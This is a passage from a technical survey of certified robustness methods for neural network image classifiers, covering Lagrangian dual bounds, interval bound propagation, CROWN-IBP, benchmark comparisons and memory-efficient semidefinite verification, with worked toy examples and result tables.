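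A tighter optimum requires considering neurons together. According to *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), all earlier dual methods gave each neuron a separate range, so the possible values of a layer's neurons formed a box. The paper replaces the boxes with zonotopes, shapes that can also represent how neurons vary together. In the toy network, the possible pairs (ẑ1, ẑ2) form a diamond inside the box, and maximizing z1 + z2 over the diamond gives the exact answer, 2, even with multipliers of 0. But the problem no longer splits into one-dimensional pieces, so each bound takes more computation.

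### Tests on networks trained without a certificate

Dvijotham and colleagues ran their main MNIST tests on sigmoid and tanh networks because, for ReLUs, their method reduces to a known linear program. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong class, or up to 45 minutes per image. They used an attack based on L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm, to find lower bounds on the error.

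For changes of up to about two of a pixel's 256 brightness levels, the certified error nearly matched the error under attack. Stanford's gradient-based certificate produced a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons.

They also trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against attacks. The CIFAR-10 network had only two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and Dvijotham and colleagues conceded that its quality was "rather poor". Their bounds for it reached a certified error of 80% at epsilon 2/255, and they believed these were the first nontrivial bounds on CIFAR-10.

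Certified training had achieved much more at larger epsilons. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford both reported MNIST results at epsilon 0.1, which is about 26 pixel-intensity levels. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that those results depend on training the network for the bound, while their method can give fairly tight bounds for any network, however it was trained.

That claim is too strong. Their Theorem 2 shows that the method can't beat the triangle relaxation on a ReLU network, and in the Stanford team's later experiment that relaxation certified none of the test images on a PGD-trained network at epsilon 0.1. The same DeepMind group also soon reported that they couldn't obtain a nontrivial bound for any of the convolutional networks they had trained against attacks, so they had to use smaller, fully connected networks with a penalty on the size of the weights.

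Two further theorems in the paper also concern small changes, measured by Euclidean distance, to the input of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. If epsilon is below a threshold computable from the weights, a simple iteration finds the exact worst case. Each step starts from the original input and moves a distance epsilon in the direction of the gradient at the previous point. This works because the gradient changes little within such a small ball. For larger epsilons, a semidefinite program can exactly solve a quadratic approximation whose error is at most a constant times epsilon cubed. Dvijotham and colleagues admit that their assumptions exclude most practical situations.

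The paper also applies the dual bound to sums of handwritten digits and to predictions about GitHub repositories.

### A second network to predict the multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues set out to verify networks that were already trained, and left training to future work. Two months later, they took it up in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018). There they explain that the original method is too slow for training because it solves an optimization problem for every example. To train certified networks, they first had to find a way to get good multipliers quickly.

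They solve this by training a second network, the verifier, to predict the multipliers. The first network, the predictor, classifies the image as usual. The verifier receives the correct label and the values of the predictor's neurons on the unaltered image, and outputs a multiplier for each equation. Since any multipliers give a valid bound, a poor prediction only makes the bound looser. If a verifier for the toy network predicted 0.4 instead of 0.5, the bound would be 3.2 instead of 3, but it would still be valid.

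Dvijotham and colleagues argue that this would not work with Wong and Kolter's dual, because a network's approximate outputs would violate the constraints on the dual's multipliers. The objection applies to the dual in its original form, but once the backward pass builds in the constraints, the only free variables are the α_j. These need only lie between 0 and 1, and a network could easily produce such values.

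Gradient descent trains both networks together on the loss

(1 − κ)·ℓ + κ·log(1 + ζ),

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, ζ is the dual bound and κ sets the balance between them. The formula is undefined when ζ is below −1, which a good certificate can easily achieve, so the software presumably used a slightly different function. Each step adjusts the verifier to tighten the bound and the predictor to classify well and be easier to certify. Stanford's first certificate also trained multipliers along with weights, but it used the same multipliers for every image, while DeepMind's verifier chooses them for each image.

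Dvijotham and colleagues compare three designs for the verifier:

- The constant verifier always outputs 0, which amounts to training on interval bounds.
- The direct verifier predicts each layer's multipliers separately, from the label and that layer's values, using a small network with 200 hidden neurons.
- The backward-forward verifier passes information from the output back to the input and then forward again. This follows the structure of the dual bound, in which each term involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers.

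DeepMind's researchers found it necessary to raise epsilon gradually from 0 to its final value during the first half of training. On MNIST and SVHN they set κ to 1, which removes the ordinary loss, so these networks learned to classify from the dual bound alone.

### Certified errors

| Data set | Epsilon | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | learned verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
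| MNIST | 0.1 | PGD attacks | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | learned verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | PGD attacks | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | learned verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | PGD attacks | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |

The certified errors on MNIST and SVHN are lower than the 5.82% and 40.67% in Wong and Kolter's first paper. On MNIST, the DeepMind method matched the Carnegie Mellon result after six minutes of training and reached its own best in 20, compared with five hours for Wong and Kolter on a slightly weaker graphics processor. Wong and colleagues posted their scaling paper in the same month as the DeepMind paper, with a certified error on MNIST of 3.67%, lower than DeepMind's, for a larger network.

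Dvijotham and colleagues claim the first nontrivial certified error on CIFAR-10, although their earlier paper made the same claim for a much smaller epsilon. Their network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. A much larger network trained against PGD misclassifies 12.7% of them, and 54.2% under attack, but has no certificate.

The certified networks were easy to verify. On MNIST, 15 milliseconds per image was enough to compute bounds close to the best possible. On SVHN, the verifier's predicted multipliers gave a certified error of 41.52%, and running the full verification algorithm on the same network lowered it to 37.56%.

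The comparison between verifiers had a less expected result. These certified errors use the predicted multipliers directly, with κ set to 1 throughout:

| Data set | Constant verifier | Direct verifier | Backward-forward verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

The learned multipliers helped on every data set, and on SVHN the backward-forward design also reduced the clean error from 24.80% to 16.59%. But training with the constant verifier, which ignores every link between neurons, came within about 0.5 percentage points of the best certified error on MNIST and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it beat Wong and Kolter's original result, although their bound is usually much tighter on a given network. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019),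 which summarizes both papers, calls the gap "surprisingly small" and says it remains unclear whether training needs tighter bounds.

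## Interval bound propagation and the training of certified networks

In DeepMind's comparison of verifiers, the constant verifier came close to the best even though it used only interval bounds. Five months later, in October 2018, most of the same team dropped the verifier network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks using interval bounds alone and got lower certified errors than Carnegie Mellon's method on most of their tests.

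Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic to a network layer by layer. Mirman and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained networks on the same bound, which they called the box, before DeepMind did. DeepMind changed the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule.

### The recipe

For a layer with weights W, IBP multiplies the centres of the incoming intervals by W and their radii (half their widths) by |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. With only these two matrix multiplications per layer, the whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training. Carnegie Mellon's method took two minutes, even with random projections.

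At the output, Gowal and colleagues assemble the worst case for each class, taking the lowest possible output for the correct class and the highest for every wrong one. They subtract the outputs before computing the bound, merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights, because bounding the outputs separately would give a looser result. Suppose the toy network had two outputs, z1 + z2 for a wrong class and z1 − z2 for the correct one. Interval arithmetic puts the wrong class's output in [0, 4] and the correct class's in [−2, 2], so the wrong class could apparently lead by 6. But the difference between the outputs is 2·z2, which is at most 4.

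The training loss is

κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case outputs).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 1/2 or 0, so the network learns to classify first. Meanwhile, epsilon rises from 0 to its final value. Intervals can grow very large as they pass through a large untrained network, and starting with a small epsilon keeps them manageable. When Gowal and colleagues ran an MNIST experiment without increasing epsilon gradually, no network got above 11.35% accuracy, which a network can reach by answering "1" for every image.

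They also found that training at a larger epsilon than the one used in testing often helped. Their best MNIST network for a test epsilon of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

### Results against Carnegie Mellon's method

DeepMind retrained networks with Carnegie Mellon's method for comparison. To avoid favouring either method's bound, Gowal and colleagues computed the certified errors with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer formulation, allowing ten minutes per image and using a linear program when time ran out.

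| Data set | Epsilon | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Carnegie Mellon | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Carnegie Mellon | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Carnegie Mellon | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
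| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Carnegie Mellon | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

IBP's advantage is largest when epsilon is large. On MNIST at epsilon 0.3, it cuts the certified error by more than two-thirds and the clean error by even more. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 2/255, the two methods tie on certified error, and Carnegie Mellon's own published figure of 46.11% is lower than both.

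Some of IBP's advantage comes from network size. The largest IBP network had 230,000 hidden units, while DeepMind could not run Carnegie Mellon's method on networks with more than 47,000. But Gowal and colleagues report that IBP also did better when the networks were the same size, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

IBP was also fast enough for ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At epsilon 1/255, a network with 1.8 million hidden units had a certified error of 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% error from always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes. But the network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for an ordinarily trained one.

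The 67.96% certified error for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 required an extra adversarial-training loss, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the DeepMind paper. Without this loss, the certified error was 72.91%. With that figure, IBP's lead over Carnegie Mellon's method falls from eleven percentage points to about six, and IBP is roughly level with DeepMind's learned verifiers, which had reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller epsilon. In their own runs of IBP, Zhang and colleagues got as low as 70.81%.

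### How training closes the gap

Interval bounds are usually far too loose to prove anything about an ordinarily trained network, but on networks trained with IBP they are almost as good as an exact solver. For MNIST at epsilon 0.3, Gowal and colleagues found a certified error of 8.21% with interval bounds and 8.05% with the solver. The gap was wider for CIFAR-10 at epsilon 2/255, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

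The toy network can show how training brings this about. Give the second input an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1, so that

z1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

With w = 1, this is the original network. The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2 for every w in this range, because x2 cancels when both neurons are on. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation, because it bounds each neuron separately, by 1 + w.

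| Upper bound on z1 + z2 | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear program | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The interval bound is 2 + 2w, so its derivative with respect to w is 2. If gradient descent adjusts only w, with a step size of 0.1, each step lowers w by 0.2 and the bound by 0.4. After five steps, w is 0 and the interval bound is exact. Adversarial training would not have changed w, because at the worst inputs, where x1 = 1 and both neurons are on, the output is 2 for any w, so the gradient with respect to w is zero.

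The final network does not use x2. That does no harm to this output, but a real network might need x2 to tell other inputs apart.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) generalize this calculation in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They start with two-layer networks without ReLUs, with weights W1 and W2. For an input ball of radius ε, the exact output radii are ε times the row sums of |W2·W1|, while interval arithmetic uses |W2|·|W1|. In the exact formula, paths from the same input to the same output can cancel if they have opposite signs. The interval formula takes absolute values before summing over paths, which prevents this cancellation. They define tightness as the exact radius divided by the interval radius. For the toy network with both neurons on, tightness is 2/(2 + 2w), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

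Interval bounds are therefore exact for these networks only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, in a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this condition lets one freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² overall input-output effects. With ten inputs and ten outputs, one can choose 19 of the 100 signs, and these determine the other 81.

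They also prove that, with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with the network's width and exponentially with its depth, and that IBP training raises it. Their experiments on ReLU networks are consistent with this. IBP training raised tightness to almost 1, while training methods that did not use interval bounds barely changed it. Certified accuracy improved with width but not with depth.

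The same pressure on the weights shows up in the trained networks. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn, so larger networks are often preferable.

An IBP-trained network can even have a higher certified error under a more sophisticated bound. Zhang and colleagues tested such a network on MNIST at epsilon 0.3 and found a certified error of 10.68% with interval bounds but 97.77% with Carnegie Mellon's bound. The original toy network suggests how this can happen. Carnegie Mellon's fixed lower line allows a ReLU's output to fall below zero, and its lower bound on z1 + z2 was −1, whereas interval arithmetic gave the correct 0. IBP training does nothing to prevent this looseness, since it doesn't affect the interval bound.

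### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are loosest early in training, before the network has adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues found that training with IBP alone often diverged. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses a tighter bound during this early stage.

CROWN computes linear bounds as Fast-Lin does, but picks the lower line separately for each unstable neuron. The line is z ≥ ẑ if u > −l, and z ≥ 0 otherwise. CROWN normally runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron to find its range. CROWN-IBP gets these ranges from interval arithmetic and runs backward passes only from the outputs. MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers have ten outputs, so CROWN-IBP takes about ten times as long as an ordinary pass, while full CROWN takes roughly Ln times as long in a network with L layers of n neurons.

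Training uses a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight β on the CROWN-style one, and any such average is still a valid bound. On the toy network, where the bounds are 3 and 4, β = 0.5 gives 3.5. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 as epsilon rose, so that training ended with interval bounds alone. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β at 1.

CROWN-IBP lowered the certified error on MNIST at epsilon 0.3 to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified error was 46.03%, level with Carnegie Mellon's best network, and its clean error was lower. At 8/255, its certified error was 66.94% and its clean error 54.02%. Zhang and colleagues also certified CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255 for the first time. Their best certified error there, 76.80%, was lower than the one Wong and colleagues had published for 8/255.

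The tighter bound helped throughout training when epsilon was small. For larger epsilon, it helped at the start, but finishing with the loose bound worked best.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one has at least as many certificates as the best network for the looser one. But gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the best network, so training with the tighter relaxation may not produce a better one.

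Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified each trained network at epsilon 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, by how much it could certify on a normally trained network over a range of epsilons.

| Relaxation | Tightness score (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
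| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β kept at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Carnegie Mellon's bound, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses interval bounds for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear rule for stable ones. It is provably tighter than IBP, so its lower result must come from the optimization. Because every relaxation trained the same network, IBP's ability to handle larger networks can't explain the result either. Across six combinations of data set and architecture, IBP came first in five.

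Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. In a simplified version of their example, a neuron computes ReLU(x + w) with x in [−1, 1]. Its true minimum is 0 for any w up to 1. When w is slightly negative, CROWN uses the lower line z ≥ 0, which gives the correct minimum. When w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to z ≥ ẑ and the lower bound drops to almost −1. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect the jump, so a training step can land on the wrong side and make the bound much worse. hBox has similar jumps where neurons become stable, but IBP and Carnegie Mellon's bound have none.

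The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights along the gradient, interval bounds change linearly, with occasional kinks. hBox's bounds do the same but also have jumps. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and Carnegie Mellon's bound multiply by factors such as u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on earlier weights, and these factors build up from layer to layer. In the worst case, Carnegie Mellon's bound for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons becomes a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

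Most of the evidence is a correlation across five relaxations, and their continuity and sensitivity don't fully explain the ranking. CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1 is discontinuous and sensitive, while Carnegie Mellon's bound is continuous and tighter, but CROWN-IBP produced the better network in all six comparisons.

A more controlled experiment supports the role of discontinuity. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening each interval before it reached a ReLU. The continuous version always extended both ends by 1. Other versions extended them by a varying amount of at most 1, which jumped as the weights changed, so these versions were tighter but discontinuous. The continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The version with few jumps certified 81.8%, so the extra tightness helped, but the version with the most jumps certified only 57.0%.

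Zhang and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that linear relaxations restrict the weights too strongly when epsilon is large. In their test of Carnegie Mellon's method on MNIST, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank once epsilon passed about 0.2, while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Both explanations could be right, since a network stuck at a poor optimum may also have small weights.

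Making the tight relaxations easier to optimize has proved difficult. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the results beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss instead, which should remove its jumps and many of its local optima.

Expertise in convex optimization does not explain IBP's success well. DeepMind's team had shown that expertise by building a Lagrangian dual, but it got better results with IBP, which needs no optimization beyond ordinary training. Much of the later work on why IBP succeeds came from ETH Zurich, in papers co-written by Martin Vechev, whose group had reached the same bound through program analysis.

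### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and an attack underestimates it, so several newer methods train on an estimate between the two. This estimate is not a valid bound, but the certificates remain valid because a separate, sound verifier produces them after training.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs a PGD attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the input it finds. Suppose the attack on the original toy network finds (1, 0), and the box extends 0.2 in each direction but stops at the edge of the square. Then x1 lies in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], so each neuron is at most 1.2 and the interval bound is 2.4, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the bound of 4 that IBP gives on the whole square. But if the attack gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), both neurons output 0 everywhere in the small box, and the method gives 0, far below the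 true maximum.

TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest, so that the two methods' errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

These methods also restrict the weights less. In a 2023 study of tightness, Mao and colleagues found that these methods increase tightness less than IBP does but perform better, which suggests that IBP makes networks tighter than necessary.

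### Certified accuracy under equal tuning

Comparisons between these methods were unreliable because researchers often copied competitors' published figures, even though the verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning differed. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark published at ICML 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks with each method on the same architecture, tuned each method systematically and certified the resulting networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. They also fixed faults in how earlier software handled batch normalization. The results for CIFAR-10 are below. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the certified error.

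| Training | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
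| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, adding attacks to training is clearly worthwhile. With equal tuning, MTL-IBP certifies 8.4 percentage points more images than IBP, down from 10.4 in the published figures, and classifies 11.3 points more unaltered images correctly.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over well-tuned IBP in certified accuracy shrinks to 0.13 points, and its gain is mainly in clean accuracy. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison is 35.44%, De Palma and colleagues' original result for MTL-IBP. That is a certified error of 64.56%, only about two points below CROWN-IBP's 2019 result. At 2/255, certified error fell by more than ten points over the same period, from 46.03% to 35.59%.

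Certified training still lowers clean accuracy substantially. With ordinary training, the same architecture classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best certified network at 2/255 scores more than 12 points lower, and the best at 8/255 scores 37 points lower.

A better verifier would not help the MTL-IBP network much at 8/255, because the limitation is the network itself. The strongest attacks Mao and colleagues tried left it with an accuracy of 36.02%, so at most 0.61% of the images could be robust but uncertified. A network trained adversarially with PGD had almost the same accuracy under attack, 35.93%, but its clean accuracy was 24 points higher. At this epsilon, getting a proof meant giving up those 24 points. The verifier could not certify the PGD-trained network on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

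Research in 2026 still builds on IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains certified networks to learn from networks that withstand attacks but have no certificates. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) addresses tuning for several objectives at once, which is useful because a gain in certified accuracy can reduce clean accuracy.

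## Semidefinite verification of networks not trained to be verified

Training on interval bounds gives certificates only for networks trained to have them. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues from DeepMind, Google, Stanford and Berkeley returned to networks trained without this method. They call a network verification-agnostic if its training took no account of how anyone would later verify it. The team included Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had devised both of Stanford's semidefinite certificates, and Dvijotham was the first author of DeepMind's papers on the Lagrangian dual.

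They argue for leaving training alone partly on practical grounds. Companies often have specialized training pipelines that are hard to change, and developers who don't have to satisfy a verifier can use whatever makes a network accurate and hard to attack. Changing the classifier's training also doesn't always help, because some specifications contain another network, such as an image generator that models changes in lighting, and the verifier has to handle that network too.

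### The memory obstacle

The team started from Stanford's second semidefinite program, which writes each ReLU as a quadratic equation. Standard solvers need too much memory to solve it for convolutional networks of practical size.

If a network has n activations (its inputs and neuron values), the matrix of their products has about n² entries. At each step, an interior-point solver, the standard kind, solves linear equations with roughly one unknown per entry, and therefore on the order of n⁴ coefficients. For 10,000 activations, Dathathri and colleagues estimate that this needs about 10 petabytes of memory. The matrix of products itself would fit in less than one gigabyte.

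The SDP-FO method needs memory proportional to n. "FO" stands for "first-order", because the method uses only gradients. It never solves the large system of equations, and it doesn't store the matrix while it searches for a bound.

### Reducing the program to one eigenvalue

SDP-FO uses weak duality, with a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. In the toy network, one multiplier λ, shared by the two quadratic ReLU equations, is enough:

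L = z1 + z2 + λ·z1(x1 + x2 − z1) + λ·z2(x1 − x2 − z2).

The added terms are zero for every real input, so any upper bound on L is also an upper bound on z1 + z2. (The paper prints the constraint terms with the opposite sign, which would not give an upper bound and is presumably a slip.)

L is a quadratic function of the activations, and maximizing such a function over a box is still hard in general. SDP-FO therefore bounds it with an eigenvalue, as Stanford's first certificate did. It first uses each activation's known range to rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. Let v be the vector that contains the number 1 followed by the rescaled activations. Then

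L = c + ½ v·Mv,

where the number c and the symmetric matrix M depend on the multipliers. Now choose a non-negative number κ_k for each entry of v. No entry is larger than 1 in absolute value, so

L ≤ c + ½ Σ κ_k − ½ v·(diag(κ) − M)v.

If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalues, the last term can only lower the right-hand side, and c + ½ Σ κ_k is a valid bound. If its smallest eigenvalue is −m, adding m to every κ_k removes the negative eigenvalues and gives the bound

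c + ½ Σ (κ_k + m).

This correction works for any non-negative λ and κ, so an unfinished run still yields a proof. Gradient descent can adjust both freely, as long as it resets any negative values to zero.

The toy network has five values of κ, for the constant, x1, x2, z1 and z2.

| λ | κ | Smallest eigenvalue | Upper bound on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.58 | 4.45 |
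| 0.5 | (1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | (1.24, 1.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.41 |

The first row is SDP-FO's starting point, where λ is zero, κ comes from a formula, and the result is the interval bound, 4. In the second row, λ has changed but κ has not. The bound is still valid, but the correction for the negative eigenvalue makes it worse than at the start. SDP-FO therefore keeps the best bound it has found so far. The last row is the best bound the semidefinite program can give. Dathathri and colleagues prove that their formulation has the same optimum as Stanford's program when both use the same constraints, so SDP-FO saves memory without loosening the relaxation.

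### Eigenvectors from passes through the network

Each step of the search needs the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M and its eigenvector, which together give the bound and its gradient.

SDP-FO finds them with the Lanczos algorithm, which was also used in the training for Stanford's first certificate. Lanczos uses only the matrix's products with vectors, not the matrix itself. L consists of the network's layers plus some elementwise multiplications, so automatic differentiation can compute M times a vector with a few forward and backward passes. These passes run on graphics processors, as in ordinary training.

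Small errors in Lanczos matter for a certificate because the formula multiplies them by half the number of activations. With 10,000 activations, an error of only 0.00003 lowers the bound by 0.15. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Lanczos bounds differed from the exact ones by 0.14 on average, while the gap between the certified bound and the best attack averaged 0.60. Dathathri and colleagues compute every final certificate with a method that is exact to floating-point precision but takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for Lanczos.

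### Results on 500 test images

The main experiments used two convolutional designs, a small one with about 10,000 activations and a larger one with about 20,000. The "mixed" networks were trained on an average of the ordinary and adversarial losses. The linear program is Ehlers's triangle relaxation.

| Network | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, linear program | Certified, SDP-FO |
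|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, mixed training | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, mixed training at a larger epsilon | 2/255 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 26.8% | 47.8% |
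| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial training | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial training at a larger epsilon | 2/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% |

On the small MNIST convolutional network, the linear program certified two of 500 images and SDP-FO certified 439. The network misclassified 24 of the images, either unperturbed or under a PGD attack, so no verifier could have certified more than 476. The linear program therefore failed because its bound was loose, and its result is almost no evidence of how robust the network is.

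SDP-FO also did better than published results from Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver on networks with only about 1,000 activations. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, it certified 79.2% of the images, compared with 34.4% for the exact solver.

The paper counts every convolutional network it tested as verification-agnostic, but ordinary choices in adversarial training changed how easy these networks were to verify. Training against attacks of up to 4.4/255, about twice the test epsilon, tightened both bounds and lowered clean accuracy. In a separate test of a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way, without the mixed loss, the semidefinite program had almost no advantage left, with SDP-FO certifying 40.0% of the images and the linear program 38.9%. The network's clean accuracy was only 56.4%.

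Training for a certificate still gives higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 2/255, SDP-FO's best result is 47.8%, while Carnegie Mellon's 2018 ResNet reached 53.9% with nearly the same clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP later passed 64%. SDP-FO is therefore most useful to someone who has to verify a network they can't retrain.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

On a small MNIST network, an interior-point solver could find the semidefinite program's true optimum, so Dathathri and colleagues could separate the effect of the relaxation from that of their own solver, SDP-FO. Over ten images, the optimum exceeded the attack's result by 0.80 on average. SDP-FO's bound was 0.10 higher than the optimum, so most of the looseness came from the relaxation.

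Better ranges for the neurons tightened the relaxation. On the fully connected MNIST network trained against PGD, SDP-FO certified 83.0% of the images with ranges from interval arithmetic, close to the 82% that Stanford reported in 2018 for the same relaxation. With ranges from CROWN, it certified about 91%, against an upper bound of 93.4% from PGD. Much of the improvement over Stanford's result on this network therefore came from CROWN, a fast linear method.

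Certified accuracy falls further below accuracy under PGD in larger networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained at the larger epsilon, the gap is 8 points for the small design and 16 for the larger one. Among those trained close to the test epsilon, the gaps are 13 and 31 points. The training also differed between the designs, so size may not explain the whole difference, but Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap kept growing in preliminary tests on still larger networks. Memory no longer prevents SDP-FO from running on these networks, but its bounds become too loose to be useful.

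A larger epsilon also loosens the bounds. On MNIST at epsilon 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of the images for a network that kept 80.0% accuracy under PGD.

SDP-FO is also slow. On one GPU, it took up to 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and up to three hours for convolutional ones, although most runs finished sooner. An instance appears to be one image paired with one wrong class, so a single image may need nine runs.

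Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, remove this repetition. Their semidefinite program has an extra unknown for each wrong class. This unknown equals 1 for the class that comes closest to winning and 0 for the others. Solving the program once covers all the wrong classes, which matters most for data sets such as ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong classes. The program also leaves out stable neurons, including those that are always on. An always-on neuron is a linear function of the layer before it, so it needs no quadratic constraint.

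SDP-FO's code is part of Google DeepMind's *jax_verify*, a free software library that also contains many competing methods, including interval bounds, Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin, CROWN and the triangle relaxation. A user supplies a network and the ranges of its inputs, and can apply any of these five through the same interface. As of July 2024, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the library's last update as August 2023.

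### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) combines semidefinite and linear bounds. It builds on α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that searches for the best α.

Suppose the inputs to a layer of n neurons lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Each neuron's input ẑ_j then lies between −ρ and ρ, and the top edge of its triangle gives

z_j ≤ ½ẑ_j + ½ρ.

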